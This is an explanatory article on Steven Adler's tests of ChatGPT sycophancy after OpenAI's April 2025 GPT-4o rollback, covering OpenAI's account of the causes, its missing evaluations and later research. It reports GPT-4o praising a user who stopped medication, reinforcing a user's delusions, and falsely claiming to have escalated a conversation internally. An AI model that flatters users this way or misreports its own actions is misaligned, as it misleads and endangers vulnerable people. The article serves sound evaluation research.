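# Steven Adler's tests of ChatGPT sycophancy after OpenAI's April 2025 rollback

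## The withdrawn ChatGPT update and the tests OpenAI had not run

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users and agree with them far too readily. The company withdrew the update within days. On 8 May Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, published *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) in the newsletter Clear-Eyed AI. Adler ran his own tests on the restored product to learn whether it was fixed and what OpenAI would have found if it had tested for this behaviour before release.

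About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's first explanation of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Many of them brought it personal problems. In a longer second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI accepted that the behaviour raised safety concerns, including mental health and emotional over-reliance. Adler had a wider worry, that a leading AI company had missed a fault its users found over a weekend. He regards testing as the most important safety process in AI today, because a company that catches bad behaviour early can decline to use the model.

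Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The model here was GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default in spring 2025, which OpenAI updated several times under the same name. One user told the April version that they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening. According to CNN (2025), the reply began "I am so proud of you" and went on to honour the user's journey. Another user proposed selling literal "shit on a stick", and the model called the plan "absolutely brilliant" and "genius", in a reply that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced from Reddit in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Both replies became public because users posted them. Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* reported that OpenAI declined to comment to the BBC on the medication case, but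 the company has never disputed the general pattern.

Some researchers define sycophancy narrowly, as giving up truth for the sake of agreement. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, quotes such a definition from a Stanford paper. OpenAI's description was broader and included validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. A test that only checks whether a model abandons correct facts under pressure would miss the medication reply, which contains no factual claim.

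An evaluation, or eval, gives a model a fixed set of prompts and scores its answers for one ability or behaviour. To measure sycophancy, a tester might ask factual questions neutrally, ask them again with the user's opinion attached, and count how often the answers change. Because the prompts stay the same, the tester can compare one version of a model with the next.

### From release to rollback

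OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April, the date people usually use to refer to it. The company expected users to notice little. Its release note, which BGR reprinted, mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds". Complaints started immediately. By Sunday 27 April, staff had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's messages. On Monday 28 April they began replacing the new version of GPT-4o with an earlier one. This rollback took about 24 hours, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list it under 29 April.

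OpenAI published its first explanation late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), and a longer one on 2 May. Adler published his post six days later. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether on 13 February 2026, so nobody can now repeat his tests on the same product.

The rollback returned users to a version that also had the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that staff called the April version HH and that OpenAI replaced it with GG, a version from late March. Their account draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. After the episode Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG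 because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Adler therefore had good reason to ask whether the restored ChatGPT was fixed.

### Adler's work at OpenAI

Adler joined OpenAI in December 2020. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he described four stages of his work there. He first led product safety. When he arrived, the company had no content policy, and he remembers its content filter as very inaccurate. He then led the deployment of GPT-4, from shortly before the model finished training until the first approvals for early use. After that, he and a colleague, Rosie Campbell, led the dangerous capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can do particular kinds of harm. Adler's examples are tricking users into accepting insecure code and persuading them to vote a certain way. Finally, he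 researched AI agents and readiness for artificial general intelligence.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when a tester tries to elicit the capability, while a sycophancy test measures how the model treats an ordinary user who has not asked for sycophancy, and is easier to build. Adler knew from working at OpenAI how the company made and used evaluations. By then he was also a public critic of the company, and one of twelve former employees who had filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit to argue that OpenAI's nonprofit should keep control. His main charge about the April update does not depend on his credibility, because OpenAI admitted the fact behind it.

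### OpenAI's account of the cause

Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, gave the first explanation from inside the company, which turned out to be wrong. When the system prompt changed, he wrote that OpenAI had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) compares the two texts, using copies that a well-known hacker had extracted from the model. The old prompt told the model to "Try to match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase had not caused the fault and that the new prompt was a stopgap until the rollback was complete.

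In its post of 29 April, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on giving too much weight to short-term feedback, but gave few details. Its post of 2 May explained how the company trains its updates. Engineers fine-tune a base model on examples of ideal responses, then apply reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights shape how the trained model behaves.

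The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the primary signal counts, the candid answer scores higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.7 and the thumbs signal 0.3, the candid answer totals 0.68 and the flattering one 0.69. The primary signal still favours candour, but training now pushes towards flattery on every prompt where the flattering answer has the higher total.

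OpenAI called this account an early assessment and wrote that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined. The other changes included fresher data and better use of memory, which carries information about a user between conversations. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. It also defended the thumbs data as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries support the central point with employees' accounts. The teams that examined HH found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

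It is less clear how new the thumbs signal was. OpenAI's post of 29 April says the company already used thumbs feedback to teach its models, while its post of 2 May presents the feedback as an addition in this update. Both can be true if OpenAI had used the data differently before. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) read the second post as describing a first use, which surprised him because OpenAI had been collecting the data for a couple of years.

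### The checks before release

Every candidate update went through several checks before launch. The table sets out what each covered and what OpenAI reported about the April version.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Set prompts on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | "Generally looked good", including those on behaviour |
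| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | In-house specialists talk with the model and judge whether it seems helpful, respectful and in line with the company's rules | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | No separate result published |
| A/B test | A small group of users gets the new version, and the company compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

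The safety evaluations mainly checked whether the model would help users who meant harm, which does not describe someone who stops taking medication and wants to hear that this is wonderful. The tests did include health questions, but a model can do well on direct medical questions and still applaud a bad decision that someone mentions in passing.

The A/B test had a different weakness. It counted thumbs-ups, and training had already rewarded the model for the kind of answers that earn them. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore do well on the test because it flattered users. OpenAI came close to this conclusion when it wrote that its A/B tests lacked the right signals. HH also did well on commercial measures. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

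That left the spot checks, in which testers had raised what OpenAI calls "subjective flags". OpenAI says it had to choose between those flags and good numbers. It released the update because of the numbers, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but that testers had not explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had found HH off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened a channel on Slack, the company's internal chat tool, to discuss the sycophancy.

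The channel may have been part of the discussions that OpenAI mentions, and perhaps no tester used the word "sycophancy" in a formal review. The employees were also looking back after months of public criticism. But if their account is right, the people responsible for noticing the problem had identified it as sycophancy before the launch.

### The rule without a test

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already had a rule against this behaviour. The version issued on 11 April, two weeks before the update, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic" (OpenAI, 2025). Under that section, the factual content of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. When asked for a critique, the model should act as a "firm sounding board" and not as "a sponge that doles out praise". One worked example is a haiku that breaks the traditional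 5-7-5 syllable pattern. A reply that praises the poem without mentioning the pattern counts as a violation.

The rule against sycophancy is a default with the same authority as the rule against lying. A user can override either one with an explicit instruction, but not by implication. ChatGPT may give empty praise to someone who asks for it outright, but the people in the reported cases had mostly just described a plan or a decision.

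Adler criticized OpenAI for not testing whether the model followed this rule. The day before the rollback, he told Goldman it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". In his 8 May post, he wrote that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests" and so did not know that the model was disobeying the company's goals. OpenAI had written on 2 May that it "also didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy."

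Adler welcomed the admission and summed it up as "they ran no evals for sycophancy", as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. His summary is slightly broader than what OpenAI had admitted, which concerned deployment evaluations, the tests run on a model before release. OpenAI added that it was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model reflects the user's manner and views back at them, but that this work was not yet part of the deployment process.

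On 12 February, OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that it had begun gathering difficult prompts to test adherence to each principle in the Spec. Any set that covered the Spec as it stood in April would have included sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had started but not finished its sycophancy evaluations, and that Anthropic, a rival company, had built one in 2022. OpenAI did not release the first full version of its Model Spec evaluations until 25 March 2026 (Guo and Wolfe, 2026).

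OpenAI is accused of releasing models without testing them for sycophancy, even though it had forbidden the behaviour and was studying parts of it. This is arguably more awkward than ignorance, because the company could not say that nobody had thought of the problem.

The second half of Adler's sentence, that OpenAI therefore did not know, is harder to defend, because OpenAI had been warned even though it had no measurement. Mowshowitz goes further than Adler and charges that OpenAI "ignored their internal experts who noticed and raised the alarm". He would give those experts a veto that stands unless the rest of the company persuades them to drop it. If the people who know the model best think something is off, he argues, the company should at least find out why before launching. Willison, whose tone is milder, also thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B results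 overrule the spot checks.

On the evidence of 2 May alone, "ignored" and "raised the alarm" are both too strong, because OpenAI described a vague unease that it had weighed and set aside. The later testimony about the Slack channel considerably strengthens Mowshowitz's case.

The two criticisms also lead to different views of what an evaluation would have achieved. On Adler's account, OpenAI lacked information that a sycophancy score could have provided. But OpenAI disclosed that it had used its existing evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. Managers who had already discounted their own testers might well have treated a sycophancy score the same way, as one poor result among many good ones. The best reason to think a score would have helped is that a number is harder to dismiss than a feeling. OpenAI has since promised to let behavioural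 problems block a release.

### What outsiders could verify

OpenAI's report on its own failure is most credible where it hurts the company. OpenAI had little to gain by falsely claiming that an evaluation was missing, that testers were uneasy, or that it launched the update anyway, and its employees later confirmed the outline to reporters. Users' posts and the release notes support the dates.

OpenAI's explanation of the cause is less well supported. The company did not publish the weights of its reward signals, say what the primary signal measures, or report what happens when engineers remove one change and retrain. It also gave no figures from the A/B test and did not say how many testers objected or in what words. Within a week, its explanation changed from a faulty system message to short-term feedback to several changes acting together. Each version had more detail than the last, which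 is consistent with an honest investigation, but outsiders still had to take the final one on trust.

John Pressman, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the post had too little detail to show whether this was "a deployment booboo or a five alarm fire". Mowshowitz thought the disclosures were enough to condemn the process behind the launch decision, but agreed that much less was known about how the sycophancy got into the model.

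In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Alan Chan separates evidence about a developer's processes from evidence about how its models behave. Outsiders may be unable to confirm that a company followed the process it describes, and a developer can misreport that process to protect its reputation or by honest mistake. A single incident report also leaves open whether the fault was isolated or part of a larger problem. Behaviour is easier to check, since in May 2025 anyone with a ChatGPT account could ask it the same question many times and count the answers.

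## Adler's tests of ChatGPT after the rollback

Adler built and ran his tests in the week before his post. He concluded that ChatGPT's sycophancy problems were "far from fixed" and that OpenAI "might have even over-corrected". The second conclusion was surprising, because in one test the model disagreed with the user every time.

### Questions borrowed from Anthropic

Adler converted sycophancy questions that Anthropic had already published to run in OpenAI's automated evaluation software. Evaluations written for one company's models often do not work directly on another's, but the conversion took Adler, who does not claim to be a great engineer, a little under an hour. The evaluations covered 200 possible instances of sycophancy and cost about 25 cents to run.

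These figures are the strongest support in Adler's post for his complaint about OpenAI. Working alone with public materials, he had a rough measure of sycophancy within an hour. A test that could block a release would take longer, because OpenAI would have to choose a passing score and agree on what to do when a model failed. But neither money nor engineering time explains why the company had no sycophancy score at all.

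Adler wanted to count how often the model agreed without a good reason. One of Anthropic's question sets tests this with politics. An invented person gives a short self-description that hints at their views, then asks a political question with two possible answers. The software counts how often the model picks the answer that would please that person. Another set uses the same design with researchers, and the model answers "Agree" or "Disagree" to claims about their field, such as the claim that most recent work on generating text is on the wrong track.

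Questions like these are easy to score because software can compare each letter with an answer key, so nobody has to judge whether a reply was too warm.

### Measuring a shift in answers

The neutral questions matter because a model can agree with someone without being sycophantic, since it might have given anybody the same answer.

Take an invented example. A model chooses between options A and B, and in 100 neutral trials it picks A 50 times. In another 100 trials the user mentions favouring A, and the model picks A 70 times. The shift is 20 percentage points towards the user. Its standard error, which indicates how far chance alone might move the result, is

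√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.068,

or about 7 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7 to 33 points, so the model almost certainly does lean towards the user, but 200 trials leave the size of the effect uncertain. If the model had instead picked A only 30 times when the user favoured it, the shift would be minus 20 points, and the model would be contrary. A model that never picked the user's option would have a shift of minus 50, the lowest possible score from that starting point.

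On political questions, a model's own leaning can be mistaken for sycophancy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives the left-leaning answer 80% of the time, whoever is asking. It will agree with left-leaning users 80% of the time and with right-leaning users 20% of the time. A test with only left-leaning users would make the model look highly sycophantic, even though users' views had no effect on its answers. Putting each question to both kinds of user shows whether the answers change with the user's views.

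### A model that always disagreed

Adler calls his results "extremely weird" in the subtitle of his post. The model constantly disagreed with the user. If the rollback had worked, its answers should have stayed much the same whatever the user preferred, and if the rollback had failed, they should have matched the user's preference. Adler then tried several variations, which made the results more confusing. His post gives the model versions, exact wording and scores for each variation.

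Chance is not a plausible explanation. A model that ignored the user's view and was equally likely to pick either side would disagree 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts.

Constant disagreement is also a fault. A model that always disagrees breaks the Model Spec's rule about phrasing as thoroughly as a flattering one, since a user could get either answer by claiming to favour the other. A test that only counted agreement would give this model a perfect score, and a company that trained its model to lower that count could make the behaviour worse while the score improved.

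The result may still exaggerate how contrary the model was. If testers turn off the randomness in a model's choice of words, a model that leans 55 to 45 towards disagreeing on a question will disagree every time it is asked. To disagree on every question, the model would have to lean that way on all of them, and that consistency would still need explaining, but each lean could be slight. The order of the options can also mislead. If the user's favourite always comes first and the model tends to pick the second option, it will look contrary when it is only responding to position. Testers can check for this by swapping the order.

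Adler's suggestion of over-correction also does not fit well with what reporters later learned about the rollback. If GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was contrary, it was already contrary before the April update, so OpenAI's response to the crisis cannot be the cause. The new system prompt could have pushed the model too far, but OpenAI meant it only as a stopgap. Earlier training against sycophancy could also be the cause. Adler was right to write only that OpenAI "might have" over-corrected.

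Adler had earlier warned in comments to Fortune (2025) that training against sycophancy may teach a model to hide the behaviour only where it would be obvious. Sycophancy is very obvious when a question states the user's preference and then asks for a choice between two options. A model that had learned to do this could do well on such questions, or even disagree too much, and still flatter someone describing a business plan. Adler's results are compatible with that explanation, but a multiple-choice test cannot confirm it.

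### Whether a test would have caught the April update

A score for the restored model is not enough to determine what OpenAI would have learned from testing before the launch. OpenAI would have compared the April version with the one it was about to replace, which was also sycophantic.

The invented example shows why comparing two versions is harder than detecting sycophancy in one. Suppose the old version shifts 20 points towards the user and the new one 25 points, each measured with 200 trials as before. The standard error of the difference is about 10 points, twice the size of the difference, so the test would probably miss the deterioration. To measure a five-point change with a standard error of 2.5 points, a tester would need roughly 1,500 trials of each version with the user's opinion and 1,500 without it, or about 6,000 answers in all. A small test could easily have missed a modest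 change, but at Adler's cost per answer the larger test would cost less than eight dollars, which OpenAI could have afforded.

A bigger test helps only if its questions measure the behaviour that got worse. Users complained about lavish praise and encouragement for reckless decisions. The April version might have been far worse than its predecessor on both, yet barely different on political questions with two options. OpenAI could then have run Anthropic's questions, seen little change in the score and launched with more confidence.

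OpenAI "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy", Adler wrote, "[b]ut that's only part of the story". He thought people should learn from the episode how hard it will be to make AI reliably do what they want. The contrary result gives this view limited support. It suggests that a developer can suppress one fault and be left with its opposite, but a strange score on a set of forced choices may be due as much to the questions as to the difficulty of controlling the model.

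sjadler, Adler's account on the forum LessWrong, linked to the post there on the day it appeared, but the link drew no comments. The limits of the method therefore have to come from comparing it with the way people use ChatGPT.

### From set questions to ordinary conversations

Few people ask ChatGPT to choose between A and B, as the test does. The user who had stopped taking medication told ChatGPT about a decision, and the reply was harmful because it was warm. A forced choice can't express warmth or politely question a plan. It also rules out some good responses, such as declining to take sides on a political question or asking the user for more information. A model that would normally respond in one of these ways has to pick a side in the test, and its pick may be close to arbitrary.

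Small changes of wording could matter a great deal for the same reason. "I prefer A" states a preference, while "I'm fairly sure it's A" makes a claim that the model might have reason to correct. If the score varies widely between such phrasings, no single figure describes how sycophantic the model is. The confusing results of Adler's variations are a reason to distrust any one of his scores as a summary of ChatGPT. They do not undermine his claim that ChatGPT was not fixed, because a model that responds to users consistently should not produce such erratic results.

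Tests that ask a single question also miss what happens when a user persists. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes work by researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M, who found that chatbots would reject an obvious falsehood, such as a flat Earth, but repeat it after the user pushed back several times. One of the researchers, Tianyu Jiang, said that the model "will say no" at first, but that models "will give up" after a few turns. This matters for ChatGPT because someone in distress may talk to it for hours.

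Standard test questions also differ from regular use because they include no history of the user, and OpenAI had linked memory to some cases of worse sycophancy. Testers often exclude memory on purpose. When the presenter Mikah Sargent tried ChatGPT for TWiT.tv, he ran each test in its own temporary chat with personalisation turned off. This makes the results easier to compare, but the tested product differs from the one a regular user has.

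OpenAI's evaluation software sends its questions through the API, the interface programmers use to query a model directly. The model version and any system prompt there may differ from ChatGPT's. A contrary answer through the API is good evidence about the model that gave it, but whether ChatGPT's users would have seen the same answer that day depends on how closely the two setups matched.

Even a close match might not have lasted. Willison (2025) noted that the GPT-4o used in ChatGPT had already received five major updates since its launch. In a passage Willison quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the April update in advance and had said too little about the changes in its release notes. An outside tester who got a different score a week later would have struggled to tell whether the model had changed or the first result had been a fluke. OpenAI could have checked by running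 the same questions on its stored copies of both versions.

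## Evidence from real conversations and other researchers' tests

In early October 2025 Adler published a second analysis of ChatGPT, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, this time of a real conversation. "Chatbot psychosis" is a loose term for episodes in which people lose touch with reality while using a chatbot. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, had the conversation with ChatGPT and let Adler read the transcripts.

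### A million words from one user

The conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had found a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency, according to passages of Adler's analysis reprinted in the blog post *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025). After about three weeks, Google's chatbot, Gemini, helped Brooks abandon the belief.

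The New York Times, which first reported the case, dated it to May 2025. OpenAI had completed the rollback by then, so Brooks was probably talking to the restored version of GPT-4o or a close successor. OpenAI told Nolan only that the exchanges were with "an earlier version of ChatGPT" and that the company had since improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress.

Adler ran the transcript through classifiers, programs that each label messages for one kind of behaviour. OpenAI had developed them with MIT earlier in the year and made them public. The classifiers labelled more than 85% of the scored ChatGPT messages as "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming the user's "uniqueness", according to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*.

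The first percentage, 85%, is hard to interpret without a comparison. A request for help with a spreadsheet may also lead to a long run of agreeable replies, and if the classifiers labelled 60% of those as unwavering agreement, 85% would be less remarkable. The second percentage is harder to dismiss because few ordinary tasks call for telling users that they are exceptional.

Brooks's transcript supports Adler's conclusion in May that ChatGPT was not fixed, but in this case the model mostly agreed with the user instead of always disagreeing. Both results can be right because a test question has no conversation history, while by Brooks's third week the model's input also included weeks of its own praise.

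Long transcripts also reveal behaviour that nobody has thought to test. When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been feeding his delusions, he demanded that it report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now" and later that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted. The replies were so insistent that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether it had given ChatGPT a way to trigger such a review, but it had not. This was also sycophancy by the definition used for the April update, because the replies told a distressed man what he wanted to hear instead of the truth.

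### Why one case gives no rate

Adler read this conversation because it had gone badly. If one in ten million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had an experience like Brooks's, there would be 50 such people, and if one in ten thousand did, there would be 50,000. A single well-documented case would be unsurprising at either rate, so it is little help in estimating how common such experiences are. The transcript's length does not help, since every message comes from the same conversation and each reply influenced the next. Nolan cites at least 17 reported delusional spirals, at least three of them involving ChatGPT, but that count includes only cases that came to light.

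To estimate a rate, researchers need conversations that weren't selected for their outcome, and the companies hold those. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigations team was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for psychological distress. In autumn 2025 the company published an estimate, quoted by Santa Clara University, that about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania. Altman had just put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people.

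That figure counts users who seemed unwell, regardless of how ChatGPT answered them, so it does not measure how often ChatGPT was sycophantic. Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for not describing its method in detail and pointed to the company's own warning that later figures might not be comparable. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) points out that delusions are not especially rare in the general population, and that it is hard to separate cases that a chatbot caused or worsened from those that merely coincided with its use.

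In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) analysed real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, on a large scale and found rates of severe "reality distortion potential" comparable to OpenAI's estimate. They also found that Claude wrote complete romantic messages, with emojis and a time to send them, for users who appeared to use them word for word. A similar analysis of ChatGPT conversations from May 2025, scored for sycophancy, would have answered Adler's question better than any outside test could.

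### GPT-4o with simulated users

Simulated users let researchers study long conversations without waiting for someone to come to harm. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another model, Kimi K2, play a trusting person who is open to strange ideas. They wrote up 20-turn conversations that began with 14 different opening messages, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and sudden feelings of cosmic significance. They tested each opening on GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5, in both ChatGPT and the API, for a total of 56 conversations. Two research assistants marked each instance of a behaviour in a reply and rated its strength from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total of these ratings per reply.

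| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Pushing back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

In ChatGPT, GPT-4o's sycophancy score was about twice GPT-5's. The gap of 0.88 has a standard error of roughly 0.30, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o's sycophancy scores in ChatGPT and through the API differ by only 0.32, with a standard error of about 0.5, so that difference could easily be noise. The difference between the two is much clearer for reinforcing delusions. A researcher who tested GPT-4o only through the API would have judged it nearly twice as bad at this as the version people were using in ChatGPT.

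The API runs took place in early October 2025, five months after the rollback, and OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o in between, so they are indirect evidence about the restored model. Results can also go out of date quickly. In mid-August, tests of GPT-5 through the API with the same 14 openings found about ten times as much bad behaviour as good, but by October the good behaviour outweighed the bad.

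The order of events within a conversation also mattered. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o in ChatGPT calmed the user for the first five turns and even recommended professional help, then began "to escalate rapidly" after about the seventh. The conversation would have scored well in a test that stopped at turn five, before the escalation.

Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models in early summer 2025 and published their findings together that August. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) explains that the tests used simulated scenarios covering misuse, sycophancy, sabotage and self-preservation. Neither company found a seriously misaligned model, though GPT-4o was among those that cooperated more readily with misuse. Anthropic reported that every model from both companies, except OpenAI's reasoning model o3, struggled with sycophancy to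 some degree. Anthropic had a commercial reason to find fault with OpenAI's models, but it reported the same problem in its own.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested the models through developer APIs and relaxed some safeguards, because they wanted to see what the models were inclined to do. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* quotes OpenAI as saying it was "primarily interested in understanding model propensities for harmful action". The GPT-4o they tested may not have matched the version in ChatGPT. The tests are decent evidence that GPT-4o still had a sycophantic tendency in the months after the rollback, but weak evidence of how often ordinary users encountered it.

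### Taking the user's side

The ELEPHANT benchmark (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) covers the kind of reply that people complained about in April, without requiring a long conversation. The paper defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. Many of the prompts come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask other readers whether they were in the wrong. Fortune (2026) gives an example from the group's later work, in which someone had left rubbish on a branch in a park that had no bins. ChatGPT blamed the park and called the litterer "commendable" for having looked for a bin, while a popular human answer explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home.

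One part of the benchmark presents the same conflict from both sides. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gives an example in which a 15-year-old is angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. The teenager tells the story in the first version, and the mother tells it in the second. A model counts as morally sycophantic if it tells both of them that they are not at fault.

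Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they preserved the user's self-image 45 percentage points more than humans did. In 48% of the moral conflicts, the models affirmed whichever side the user took. Random verdicts would clear both parties only 25% of the time. Some of the excess may reflect leniency toward everyone, since a model that never found anyone at fault would score 100%.

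The moral test would not have detected the contrary behaviour that Adler found in May, because a model that blamed every user would get the best possible score, zero.

The first version of *ELEPHANT* came out in May 2025. Its tests ran through APIs and its averages cover many companies' models, so they are weak evidence about the particular GPT-4o that OpenAI restored. They are useful as background because they show that sycophancy was common across the industry. The April update was an extreme case. Cheng and colleagues also found that human preference datasets used in training reward the same behaviours, which fits OpenAI's account of the thumbs-up signal.

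Even a study that names GPT-4o may have tested a version other than the highly sycophantic one. 404 Media reports that *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, by researchers at City University of New York and King's College London, used a version from before that release.

### Disagreement about what to count

Differences in version and interface explain only part of the disagreement between tests. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts for *What counts as AI sycophancy?* (2026). The experts largely agreed that sycophancy is a serious problem, but they did not agree on which behaviours count as sycophantic.

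Klem and Peters note that SycEval, a benchmark that mainly measures explicit agreement with a user's factual position, ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic of a group of models, while ELEPHANT ranked it as the least. The rankings could both be correct, because a model can give up a correct answer under pressure and still tell someone plainly that they behaved badly.

Graders can disagree about sycophancy even when they share a written definition. The research assistants who graded conversations for Kirgis and colleagues all used the definition "overt praise or sycophancy towards the user", but the correlation between their scores was only 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they marked whether a reply referred the user to outside help, it was 0.68. Judging how much warmth is too much is harder than seeing whether a reply mentions a crisis line. OpenAI's own testers had faced the same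 difficulty in April.

### ChatGPT since GPT-4o

OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, so none of the 2025 figures describes the current product. The most recent solid measurement is Klem and Peters's, published in November 2026. They ran parts of ELEPHANT on ChatGPT-5.3 and on models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, using 1,000 posts by people whom Reddit readers had judged to be at fault and 1,000 conflicts told from both sides. They used software to type each prompt into the companies' public websites three times, each time in a new conversation, and also sent the same prompts through the APIs.

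Across the four kinds of social sycophancy in the test combined, ChatGPT's website scored 81.6% and its API 63.6%. On their websites, Claude scored 63.8%, DeepSeek 60.5% and Gemini 57.4%. ChatGPT's website was much more likely than its API to accept the user's framing of events (by 29.9 percentage points) and to clear both sides of a conflict (by 24.2 points). The website and API validated the user's feelings or behaviour about equally often.

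Kirgis and colleagues had found GPT-4o worse through the API than in ChatGPT, so no standard correction can turn an API score, such as Adler's, into an estimate for the product. DeepSeek's moral sycophancy was 82.3% through the API and 43.0% on its website, a larger gap than any of ChatGPT's and in the opposite direction. Most of the research has this weakness, since 96% of the 113 studies in a recent review had tested models mainly through APIs.

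For three of the four measures behind the 81.6%, the researchers chose only posts whose writers had been blamed by readers. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored those three measures, and human graders checked a sample. The total also includes softened criticism, which is sometimes only good manners, so the figure does not mean that ChatGPT flatters four users in five. ChatGPT-5.3 is also no longer OpenAI's newest model. But the problem clearly outlived GPT-4o, because in the best available evidence ChatGPT still takes the user's side in conflicts where it should not.

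## The fixes Adler proposed and what OpenAI changed

When OpenAI admitted on 2 May 2025 that it had no deployment test for sycophancy, Adler responded that he hoped the company would now make sure it had evaluations for all the goals in its Model Spec. He had already proposed two broader measures, a minimum testing period for the most advanced models and minimum safety practices for every company that builds them. He published these proposals on 16 and 30 April, before he ran his sycophancy tests, so neither was based on the tests' strange results.

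### An evaluation for every goal

The Model Spec lists the behaviour OpenAI wants, so testers can use it as a checklist. For each rule, a tester would write prompts designed to make the model break it, decide what counts as a violation, and run the prompts on every candidate version. The Spec's haiku example is close to a finished test item. OpenAI already had extensive evaluations for some rules, including those on privacy, disallowed content and which instructions take priority.

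Running the whole set would also address a weakness in how OpenAI builds updates. Engineers often test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one model. In April, changes that had each looked good may have combined to cause the sycophancy, and OpenAI could have discovered this only by testing the combined model.

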